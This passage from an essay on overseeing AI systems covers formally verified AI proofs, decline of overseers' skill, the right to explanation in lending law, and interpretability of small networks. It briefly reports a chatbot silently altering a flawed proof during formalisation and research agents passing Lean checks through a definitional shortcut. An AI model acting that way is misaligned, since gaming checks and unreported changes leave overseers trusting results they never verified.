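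Other mathematicians said that they want more from a proof than verification. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, writes that Lean can strengthen people's assessment of a result, but that they still have to work out what it says, how it relates to earlier mathematics and why it matters. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* cites a similar point from Klowden and Tao, that a reader can know a proof is formally correct without knowing why it works or how the argument might generalise. A proof that nobody understands still establishes its theorem, but mathematicians also reuse ideas, and understanding a proof may help them to prove other theorems.

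Aryal's measurements suggest that the formal proofs might be hard to learn from partly because they use intermediate claims inefficiently. He compiled a random sample of 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's library and compared them with mathlib, a library of formal proofs by hundreds of human contributors. Mathematicians normally introduce an intermediate claim to save work, because they can prove it once and use it several times. In OpenAI's library, 40 per cent of the proofs are larger with their intermediate claims than they would be without them, compared with 13 per cent in mathlib. Aryal also estimated how much shorter each proof could be if its author proved every repeated piece only once. OpenAI's proofs achieve 31 per cent of this possible saving, and mathlib's achieve 73 per cent. However, mathlib is a demanding comparison because its contributors review and polish their proofs,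 and a repetitive proof may still be comprehensible.

People can still reject a false theorem, which is the part of oversight that Lean covers. Understanding can also come later. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that an advisory group of mathematicians called the release the start of a process and said that people need time to fit the work into what they already know. Wiener's deadline seldom applies here, because a true theorem does little harm while people work out why it is true.

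### What a Lean certificate leaves open

A Lean certificate shows that a formal statement follows from its assumptions. Someone still has to check that this is the statement they meant to prove. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* explains that a definition may differ from the intended one, or that a theorem may assume conditions nothing can satisfy, in which case it is true but applies to nothing. The paper reports that Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks in one group of AI research agents in 2026 because of a shortcut in a definition. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

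A Lean certificate does not show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true theorem and asked for a Lean version. The theorem says that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who took the certificate as a check on the written proof would have believed the wrong factorisation.

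Bastounis and colleagues found subtler mismatches between OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and the Lean formalisation OpenAI published with it in September. One step in OpenAI's paper bounds the size of a function's derivatives, up to order m, by the derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean result needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it proves something weaker, by a somewhat different route. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

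Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because the prose can be ambiguous. Since this result is about all possible texts, it doesn't prevent a mathematician from confirming that the formal version of one particular theorem means the same as the original.

Mathematicians who read the paper to learn why the Navier–Stokes result holds may be learning an argument that Lean never checked. Even if everything in the paper is true, it may be what AI researchers call an unfaithful explanation of the verified proof.

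Formal checking therefore reduces how much people need to understand. They can ignore the fourteen million lines about Fermat's Last Theorem, but they still have to understand the one-line statement and the definitions it uses. They would have much less to go on without a published proof or a certificate. In October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on a sound mathematical footing. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until the proof is released, other mathematicians have little besides the company's word and the model's record.

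### Why lending is different

Lean can check a proof only if the claim being proved is stated exactly. A bank has no exact statement of what makes a decision about a loan applicant right. Whether she will repay depends on her future health, her employer and much else, and it can't be deduced from any list of rules. A model can estimate the probability that she will repay, but it can't produce a proof that a small, trusted program could check.

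A checker could still do part of the job. If the bank's policy is to refuse anyone whose repayments exceed 40 per cent of income, it could prove that the program applies this rule to every possible application. It could also prove some of the properties in a behaviour certificate, such as the one about rising incomes. But it couldn't prove that 40 per cent is the right limit or that applicants' stated incomes are true, which are often the points an applicant wants to dispute.

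Where there is no formal specification, the bank has to judge the system by outcomes, and it sees none for the people it refuses. It could lend to a small random sample of them to find out how many would repay. Suppose it lends to 50 of every 1,000 people the system would have refused, and 35 repay while 15 default. The bank can then estimate that perhaps 700 of every 1,000 people the system refuses would have repaid, but it still doesn't know which of the other 950 applicants it should have accepted. Some decisions can't be tested this way. A hospital can't withhold a treatment that its doctors believe a patient needs just to find out whether the system that recommended it was right.

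Without an explanation, people can oversee some decisions better than others. Formal proofs are the easiest, because a computer can check each one completely. Weather forecasts come next, since everyone finds out within days whether they were right. Refused loans are much harder, and decisions whose consequences appear only after many years, or in rare emergencies, may be harder still. For these, people have to rely more on their own understanding of the task.

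### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people who rely on AI for their reasoning gradually lose this understanding, and that oversight fails once they have lost too much of it. They define the Cognitive Integrity Threshold as the minimum understanding of a task that a person in a given role must keep in order to oversee an AI system in more than name. It consists of three capacities:

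- *Verification* is the ability to find unsupported steps and contradictions in the system's output, even when the output reads well.
- *Reconstruction* is the ability to rebuild the reasoning without the system's help, under time pressure.
- *Boundary awareness* is the ability to recognise when a case should not go ahead and to pass it on to someone else.

They hold that strength in one capacity cannot make up for a failure in another.

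In their account, people start to fall below the minimum when they receive finished answers. Someone who used to build a solution step by step now checks whether a complete one sounds right. The work no longer includes the steps where they would have stated an assumption or looked for missing evidence. Untested assumptions pile up, but nothing seems wrong because most of the answers are good.

A loan officer might have spent two years approving or rejecting a system's recommendations, sixty a day, each with a paragraph of reasons. Then a large employer changes the format of its payroll files, and the system starts to treat monthly incomes as yearly ones. The officer may notice an unusual number of refusals. To fix the problem, she has to work out which assumption has failed, which applicants it affects and what the bank should do about them in the meantime. The reason given for each refusal,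 that the recorded income is too low, will be correct but won't help her much.

According to Lin and colleagues, more accurate systems do not remove this danger. If a system is nearly always right, its users get less practice at finding errors and are less likely to notice that their skill has declined. Telling people to be more vigilant does not help on its own, because a vigilant officer may see the problem and not know how to deal with it.

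People need less skill to oversee a job than to do all of it by hand. In their examples, a programmer doesn't need to remember a language's syntax, but has to be able to reason about what the code must always preserve and how it could fail. A doctor may use AI for diagnosis, but has to be able to spot contradictions and know when to escalate.

Still, Lin and colleagues overgeneralise when they write that an operator who cannot reconstruct a system's logic becomes a passive approver. A mathematician who relies on a Lean certificate can reject any proof that does not check, even if she cannot reconstruct a single page of it. She does need to understand the formal statement well enough to see whether it is the right one. Their definition allows for this, since it makes the minimum depend on the domain and the role. But then reconstruction is essential only where people cannot independently check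 the result, as with most of the loan officer's work.

### Does oversight fail abruptly?

Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses at a threshold instead of declining steadily. They argue that small losses of understanding add up unnoticed until people can no longer manage the system and the losses of safety become disproportionate. The paper's main text describes how this might happen but reports no measurements of it. Its diagram shows understanding falling smoothly as people delegate more. The line across the diagram, marking where oversight becomes empty, illustrates the claim and is not a finding.

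Part of the argument shows only that people would discover the failure suddenly. Suppose a bank has two serious anomalies a year, and its staff's chance of recovering from each one falls steadily from 90 per cent to 40 per cent over ten years. The expected number they fail to recover from also rises steadily, from 0.2 to 1.2 a year. The bank may well have no failures for several years and then a disaster, and people will say that oversight collapsed. But the disaster would have revealed a gradual decline that had no threshold.

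The three capacities don't obviously lead to a late collapse either. If an overseer needs all of them to recover from an anomaly, and each works independently with probability p, then the chance of recovery is

p × p × p = p³.

The chance is 73 per cent when p is 0.9, 51 per cent when p is 0.8 and about 13 per cent when p is 0.5. It falls fastest at the start, so on this simple model the first losses of understanding do the most damage. A system with a threshold would behave in nearly the opposite way, working well until it reached a critical point.

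A team with several overseers could behave more like the picture Lin and colleagues have in mind. If five people check a case independently and any one of them can save it, the chance of recovery is 1 − (1 − q)⁵, where q is each person's own chance. When q falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the team's chance drops only from nearly 100 per cent to 97 per cent, but when q falls from 0.5 to 0.1, it drops to 41 per cent. The extra people make up for most of the early losses, and then the decline speeds up. The curve is still smooth, with no sudden drop, and it would bend less if all five had come to rely on the same system and tended to miss the same errors.

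Two other mechanisms, a deadline of the kind Wiener described and a vicious circle, could produce a more abrupt change. People learn by finding errors, so those who understand less find fewer errors, learn less, and understand still less the following year. If this effect is strong enough, two banks that start with slightly different levels of understanding could diverge until one has competent staff and the other has staff who can only approve decisions. Lin and colleagues describe the parts of such a circle, but they do not show that it is strong enough to produce a tipping point.

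Ratti, by contrast, treats control as a continuum, at least in science. In his account, scientists have more control the more fully a tool meets the conditions of tracking and tracing. The two positions are compatible if control varies continuously but harm rises sharply below some level of control. Researchers have to measure a given workplace to learn which position describes it.

An experiment that compares people who use AI with people who don't, or a study of the same people before and after they start using it, could show that skill declines. But either would give only two data points, too few to distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual decline. Researchers also need to test people on the anomalies that oversight is supposed to catch, because average performance on routine cases could hide the decline.

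Lin and colleagues recommend drills that could serve as such tests. An institution would occasionally take away the AI's help to see whether staff could still reason through a case, or plant errors to see whether staff found them. A bank could randomly assign its loan officers to use the system for 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of their files, then a year later give them all the same set of files with planted errors. If the groups corrected 90, 88, 86, 40 and 38 per cent of the errors, that would be good evidence of a break somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent reliance. If they corrected 90, 78, 66, 54 and 42 per cent, the decline would be serious but without a break. Random assignment matters because officers who are already struggling might otherwise choose to rely on the system most.

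Even if the decline were smooth, the bank would still need a minimum standard for signing off on loans, and the Cognitive Integrity Threshold could serve as one. When overseers cannot meet the standard, Lin and colleagues recommend redesigning the work so that the overseers understand more of it, narrowing their role and adding a second reviewer, or giving responsibility to people who can exercise it. Otherwise, the loan officer takes the blame for errors she had no realistic chance of catching.

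## Must whoever decides be able to give reasons?

A bank's lending system could be right about 99 applicants in 100, and its staff could catch most of the errors, while nobody could tell a refused applicant why the system had turned her down. Many people would feel that she still had a complaint. Her complaint rests on the norm that nobody may impose a decision on others without being able to give reasons for it, however accurate the decision is. Supporters of this norm have to show what decision-makers owe the people they decide about, and why that includes reasons.

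### Danaher on rule by algorithm

*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) is about public decisions that the state can enforce, such as court judgments and tax audits. An "algocracy" is a system of governance in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do within it. Danaher asks whether such a system can be legitimate, meaning able to rightfully exercise authority over people's lives.

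He thinks good results cannot make a procedure legitimate on their own. If they could, a court might treat witnesses cruelly whenever this produced more accurate evidence. He borrows the rest of his argument from the philosopher David Estlund, who wrote about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Even if experts would govern better than everyone else, Estlund argued, they have to be able to justify their procedures in terms that other people can understand. Danaher puts algorithms in the place of the experts:

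1. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to take part in them and to comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems reduces people's scope for doing either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of the procedures.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where a program assigns each new item to any shelf that has room. The workers know that this saves space and time, but they can't find anything unless the program directs them. Danaher fears that governments could end up in a similar position by adopting one useful system after another.

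Danaher says that citizens don't understand a tax agency's system well enough if they know only that it picks out the people most likely to be evading tax. To respect citizens as moral equals, the agency has to let them scrutinise the factors the system uses, though not every detail of the computation. He also doubts that human review would solve the problem. A reviewer who can't follow the system can't check how it reached a decision, and if only specialists can follow it, citizens and courts have to take the specialists' word for it, which would be epistocracy again.

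This last step is demanding, since people already rely on experts in most public decisions. Danaher acknowledges this reliance but regards it as a compromise that we should overcome if we can. He gives little weight to the difference between a system that nobody understands and one that specialists understand, which a citizen can challenge with the help of an expert witness.

Danaher also doesn't call for a ban. He describes opacity as "just one moral mark against" algorithmic systems, to be weighed with benefits such as catching more tax evaders or leaving officials less room for prejudice. In his view, a government that nobody can understand loses some of its legitimacy, but a large enough benefit might justify the loss. His argument therefore supports treating opacity as a harm that grows by degrees more than it supports an absolute limit.

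### Vredenburgh on the right to explanation

Kate Vredenburgh comes closer to setting a threshold, and her argument covers private institutions too. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. Her real example is from Washington, D.C., which introduced a model to rate teachers as part of an effort, begun in 2009, to improve its schools. The city used the ratings in deciding whom to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain the scores. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

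Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such a right has to protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy. People exercise it when they comment on a proposed rule, work out how to qualify for something under an existing rule, or challenge a mistake. It matters most in institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them.

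She argues that for this they need the rule behind the decision, together with the reasons for the rule or general facts about how to satisfy it. They don't usually need the decision-maker's private motives or a record of the computation. The Australian government, for example, used an algorithm to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The algorithm spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If a fruit picker earned $26,000 in six months and claimed benefits for the other six, it would credit her with $1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and the government could demand money she didn't owe. After campaigners publicised the method, people were able to correct such mistakes without finding out how the algorithm had handled their own files.

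The example favours Vredenburgh's argument because the algorithm followed a simple rule that people just had not heard about. A neural network may not follow any rule short enough to publicise. She suggests institutions could explain such a network with a simpler model that gives similar outputs, but admits the simpler model may be inaccurate and give people only an illusion of understanding.

To challenge a decision, people may need an explanation as well as evidence that something was wrong. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and Vredenburgh argues that they would need to know why employers consider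 a test relevant to the job before they could see what to object to. Because even a good explanation may be hard to use, she thinks institutions should also provide free experts, like the caseworkers who help people claim welfare.

Her version of the norm depends on what is at stake. If little is, there is no right to an explanation. If a procedure imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to, an institution may use it only if people have the opportunity to understand how to meet its rules. If it distributes benefits such as jobs, a more abstract explanation is enough, as long as it leaves all applicants equally well placed. Refused benefits can add up to a harm, though. An employer who rejects Behm has only withheld a benefit, but when every employer uses a similar test, he can't get work.

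According to a summary by the research group MINT, Karlan and Kugelberg's *No right to an explanation* (2025) grants that explanations sometimes matter but argues that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Vredenburgh could accept part of this, since she makes exceptions when the stakes are low and warns that an explanation is no use to someone who cannot appeal.

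### What the applicant could have changed

Opacity can also prevent people from planning. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, calls a system opaque to a person to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp what causes its outcomes. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if changing X, while leaving the other causes alone, changes Y or the chance of Y. If better references would have improved a candidate's chances, her weak references help explain why she didn't get the job, even if references appear nowhere in the program's code.

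People prepare for important decisions years ahead. They study for the degree that employers want, or drive carefully to keep their insurance cheap. Vaassen argues that they lose some control over their lives if they can't find out what counts. Even if an opaque system were accurate, fair and trusted, and a second system checked all its results, people would still not know how to influence its decisions. This is partly true by definition, because Vaassen uses "opacity" to mean not knowing how to affect the outcome, but the loss to the person is real whatever we call it.

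To plan, people need the explanation before the decision. A student choosing a course has to know what employers' systems will favour when she graduates. If developers retrain their models every few weeks, even a perfect explanation of this month's model may not help her much.

The autonomy argument also applies mainly to things people can change. An applicant who learns that her date of birth counted against her can't change it, though she may complain or apply elsewhere. *Conceptualising Contestability* notes, in its discussion of earlier work, that advice on how to reverse a decision assumes the decision was correct. Someone whose file contains another person's debts needs the file corrected and shouldn't be told to pay them off.

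Vaassen wants people to know what causes the system's decision, whereas Vredenburgh would tell them the general rules and what tends to cause the result the institution cares about, such as repaying a loan. Suppose a system favours people who fill in the form on a laptop. An applicant who knows this can borrow a laptop and get the loan without being any more likely to repay it. Vredenburgh's kind of explanation discourages such tricks, but it might never mention laptops, and then an applicant who only has a phone would not find out why she keeps being turned down.

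### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

European law already requires some explanations. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made by a machine alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Where it allows them, for instance because the person has consented, Article 22 lets her give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed about whether these provisions amounted to a right to explanation, as *Explanation and the right to explanation* mentions. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on the question in a case about a phone contract.

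An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so she had particular reason to wonder why she had been refused.

CK took the matter to the Austrian data protection authority. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that a court later found Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved. Vienna's city council then had to enforce a court order that the company explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. The company gave only limited explanations and claimed trade secrecy, according to Inventa's *Balancing access and trade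 secrets in automated credit-scoring*. An Austrian court asked the Court of Justice how far CK's right to an explanation went.

Dun & Bradstreet had only assessed CK, and the operator had turned her down. The Court of Justice had addressed this kind of split in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when it makes, keeps or ends a contract. Otherwise each company could have said the other was responsible for the decision.

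The ruling in CK's case entitles people to an explanation of how a company reached its decision about them. The explanation must enable them to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles so that people can tell which of their personal data it used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). This explanation takes the place of disclosing the algorithm, so a company that only sent CK its model's weights would presumably not have met its duty.

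A company that thinks the information contains a trade secret has to inform an authority or a court, which weighs the customer's rights against the company's. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* adds that this can happen in private. A judge might therefore learn more about the refusal than the customer does. This arrangement prevents a company from deciding for itself what to keep secret, but it could leave the customer dependent on somebody else to spot the mistake.

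The word "actually" in the Austrian order matters because a plausible account of how credit scoring generally works would not tell CK what Dun & Bradstreet did with her data. A company that can't find out what its system did therefore seems unable to comply. For the decisions it covers, the ruling comes close to the norm that nobody may impose an unexplained decision, however accurate. But it covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and scores that others rely on heavily. If a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, the ruling may not apply to the lender.

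### Reasons rather than mechanisms

In the United States, creditors have to give consumers the "principal reasons" for an adverse decision, and consumers don't first have to show that anything unfair has happened. Vredenburgh contrasts this with US employment discrimination law, under which an employer has to justify a hiring procedure only once there is evidence against it. Under one official rule of thumb, a hiring rate for one group that is less than 80 per cent of another's counts as evidence of discrimination. An employer that hires 50 per cent of the applicants from one group and 35 per cent from another falls below that mark, because the second rate is 70 per cent of the first. Vredenburgh explains the difference between the two laws by saying that a single credit decision usually matters more than one employer's answer to one application.

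None of these rules requires anyone to trace a computation. A lender might satisfy the American rule by telling someone that her credit history is too short and her debts are too high, provided these really were the main reasons. The lender may have to experiment with the model or look inside it to find this out, but the customer only needs the result. So the law asks for reasons that people can use, and an account of the mechanism matters only as a means of finding them. (Whether the reasons that current methods produce are faithful is a question for the science of explanation.)

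Reasons are of limited use without a working appeals process. *Conceptualising Contestability* cites a survey of 519 social media users whose posts or accounts had been moderated. Of these, 230 tried to appeal, and many complained that they could find no instructions or never got an answer. The paper also cites cases in which US states used algorithms and failed to notify people of a decision, explain it adequately or tell them how to appeal.

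### Are people any less opaque?

One objection is that human decision-makers are opaque too. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes Zerilli and colleagues (2019), who argue that people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. People accept a judge's sentence without examining the judge's brain, so demanding that a machine reveal its workings may be a double standard.

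This is a good objection to demanding the full mechanism, but not to demanding usable reasons, which we already expect from people. Vaassen points out that a hiring committee explains a rejection by saying that the candidate lacks experience, not by describing its members' neurons. He and Vredenburgh would both object to a human committee that kept its criteria secret, as the human court does in *The Trial*.

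The point about invented reasons is more difficult, because if people invent their reasons, those reasons may be worth little. But others can assess a stated reason whatever led to the decision. If a judge says she imposed a longer sentence because of a previous conviction, an appeal court can check whether there was one and whether it justifies the extra years. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. A judge who is wrong about how she reached her decision can still justify it.

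If a justification were all that mattered, as that reply implies, a company could let a machine decide and have a clever employee think up a respectable reason for each result. A prejudiced official can invent reasons for their decisions in the same way. So the true reasons matter too. US discrimination law already treats people as opaque, which is why courts look at statistics instead of relying on what employers say about their motives.

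Another advantage of people is that we can question them. When Indiana automated its welfare system in a pilot programme, some people received notices refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate". Vredenburgh quotes a state senator who said that they used to be able to call a caseworker and find out which paper or signature was missing, but now had nobody to call. The caseworker could answer follow-up questions, and perhaps admit that the office had lost the form, even though her brain was no easier to understand than the new system. A chatbot can answer questions too, but its answers may not describe how it or another system reached a decision.

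Our shared background makes other people easier to anticipate. A driver knows roughly which mistakes other drivers make, because she has the same kind of eyes and has been tired herself. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway. Few people would have thought to test for that. But a shared background can also mislead us if we share the prejudices of the person we are trying to understand.

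Scale also gives us a reason to examine automated systems more closely than people. A loan officer with an odd dislike of laptops affects only the people who come to her desk, and they can try another branch. If every branch uses the same system, applicants face the same oddities wherever they go. Vredenburgh notes that personalised explanations are less important where lenders use a variety of scoring models. On the other hand, a developer can test a system for bias by running it on a million invented applicants, which nobody can do with a loan officer.

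These differences suggest that when a machine decides, it may take more work to give the person affected reasons they can use and challenge. They don't show that human decision-makers should be held to a lower standard.

### London's argument from medicine

In *Artificial intelligence and black-box medical decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues that insisting on explanations can lead to deaths. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London concludes that with diagnostic systems, too, patients care more about whether they work than about how.

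Suppose one system finds 95 of every 100 tumours but nobody can explain its results, and a simpler system finds 90. A hospital that chooses the simpler system misses five more tumours in every 100. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of some benefit to patients that makes up for such risks. Hatherley and colleagues cite a citizens' jury whose members were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

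But a doctor who prescribes aspirin can give a reason, which is that it has relieved pain in a great many people like her patient. She may not know how it works, but the legal duties described above don't require her to. The patient can also decline the pill. The comparison works less well for a hospital that uses an opaque system to decide who gets an intensive-care bed. A patient who doesn't get one hasn't agreed to anything, and hearing that the system is usually right gives him nothing to check against the facts of his own case.

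Another reply accepts that outcomes are what count but denies that the most accurate system always produces the best ones. Usually a person uses the system's output to make decisions about the patient, and how well that person uses it matters as much as how accurate it is. Buijsman describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters given a system that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those given one that was 75 per cent accurate. The group with the more accurate system spent less time on the task and made fewer clicks, apparently because they trusted the system too much.

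People can also trust a system too little. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews, with advice from a system that was 86 per cent accurate. When its advice differed from their answer, they kept their answer 72 per cent of the time, and they did no better with the advice than without it.

Whether explanations would help is less certain. In a study by Spatola, participants solved puzzles with a chatbot that either gave only answers or also explained them. Those who got only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it when it became less accurate. But Buijsman acknowledges that in many experiments the usual kinds of explanation, such as scores for how much each factor counted, made little or no difference. He thinks this is because they left the systems just as opaque, and points out that participants who received them were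 no better at predicting what the system would do. This is plausible, but it risks counting something as an explanation only if it helps. For now, the evidence that accurate systems can lead to poor decisions is stronger than the evidence that explanations prevent them.

The choice between accuracy and explanation may also be less sharp than in the tumour example. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear tendency for more explainable systems to be less accurate. If a hospital can have both, London's argument gives it no reason to prefer the opaque system. Buijsman concedes that outcomes favour London's position when the hospital can't have both and the opaque system leads to better results once doctors are using it. The remaining argument for explanation is then the patient's claim to understand and challenge a decision about him.

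### Explaining the decision but not the system

Buijsman proposes keeping opaque systems away from the decisions that need reasons. One of his examples, taken from Zerilli and colleagues, is a health insurer whose system scores each claim. The insurer pays automatically if the score is high enough. An employee reviews every other claim without help from the system and approves many of them. Nobody understands the system in detail, but a person makes every decision to reject a claim and can give reasons for it.

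In another of his examples, a system for suspected sepsis suggests which tests to run next. Doctors make the diagnosis from the test results, and they can explain that diagnosis in the usual way. The norm applies to decisions, so an institution can use a system it can't explain as long as somebody can explain the decision.

The employees have to be able to judge a claim by themselves, and they could lose that skill if the system handles most of the work. They also have to judge each claim from scratch. If they come to assume that the system's refusals are justified, the insurer will again be refusing people for reasons nobody knows.

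The method also works only if the institution can approve one person without refusing another. An insurer can usually pay a valid claim without turning down anyone else's. A hospital with one donor liver can't automate only the approvals, because giving the liver to one patient means refusing it to everyone else on the list. If an opaque system ranks the patients, no human makes a separate decision that the hospital could explain. On Vredenburgh's view, the hospital would then have to be able to tell the other patients what rule it used to choose, or stop using the system to choose.

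## Is opacity built into a system, or a lack of tools?

A hospital that has to explain how its system ranks patients, or else stop using it, will want to know whether better tools would make an explanation possible. People who doubt that there is any threshold can build an objection on Humphreys's definition of opacity:

1. Whether a system is opaque depends on who is asking and when, as well as on the system.
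2. What a person can know about it depends partly on the instruments she has.
3. A new instrument can therefore make the system less opaque to her while every parameter in it stays the same.
4. So no property of the system alone, such as its size, fixes the point at which people stop understanding it.

This is a good objection to the view that systems become incomprehensible at, say, a billion parameters. But the third step shows only what a new instrument can do, not that one exists, will be invented in time, or is available for every system. Zednik expects better techniques to shrink the range of what people cannot know, but allows that some systems may stay opaque even to people with the most powerful techniques.

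Instruments also don't change the person who reads them. A microscope enlarges a cell until the eye can see it, and an instrument for understanding a network must likewise turn millions or billions of numbers into an account a person can follow. If the shortest accurate account of the hospital's ranking ran to a million pages, printing it would hardly help the surgeon. So the objection depends on whether short, accurate accounts exist and whether people can find them.

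### A network that adds on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found such an account for one very small transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. It had about 226,000 parameters, going by the dimensions the paper lists. They trained it to do modular addition, which is like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock. Their clock had 113 hours, so 100 + 30 = 17. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

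At first the network memorised the training pairs and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it abruptly began to get the others right too. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

To find out what the network had learned, Nanda and colleagues used mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that tries to recover a network's computation from its internal parts. They noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. A standard mathematical tool, the Fourier transform, splits such a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were at all strong in the network's representation of its inputs, and the later layers made real use of five. From this and other clues they worked out the network's method:

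1. It places each input number on a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. It combines the two points into the point for a + b, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb. Going all the way round the circle takes off 113 automatically.
3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
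4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the scores, and picks the answer with the highest total.

The last step makes the method reliable. With any single value of k, some wrong answer scores 0.998, which is hard to tell from the correct answer's 1. If all five values count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

A regular pattern inside a network might be a by-product that plays no part in its answers, so Nanda and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the network. They measured its loss, a penalty for putting too little probability on the correct answer. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except those five lowered it by 70 per cent, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with simple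 trigonometric formulas. The loss rose by 3 per cent and the network got just as many answers right. Finally, they blocked the ten channels (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) through which the middle layer was supposed to pass on its results. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the roughly 4.7 that a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

This is stronger evidence than a plausible story would be, because each test could have gone the other way.

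### Clocks and pizzas

Later researchers revised parts of this account. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on a 59-hour clock. One design learned how much attention to give each input, while the other gave each input a fixed amount. They concluded that the first design used the method above, which they named the clock, and that the second used a different method, which they named the pizza.

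A pizza network averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, as does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and in general the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The network can therefore find the sum from the line the midpoint is on.

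The method fails for numbers opposite each other. On an ordinary clock, 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. The networks avoided this problem by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one network to a single circle, it got 32.8 per cent of its answers right. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent.

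They had good evidence that the two methods differed. In a pizza network the score should be

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c),

so the network should be less sure of its answer when the inputs are far apart on the circle. For single circles in the second design, this formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent.

Neither paper had explained how the middle layer does its part. They described what went into it and what came out. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for pizza networks. They found that the units together estimate the area under a curve, in the way a student might by adding up the areas of thin rectangles. Each unit contributes one rectangle to an approximation of

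∫ g(cos(s/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(s − wc),

where s = w(a + b), φ runs from −π to π, and g replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is two-thirds of the score in the third step above. They worked this out on one network and confirmed it on another 150.

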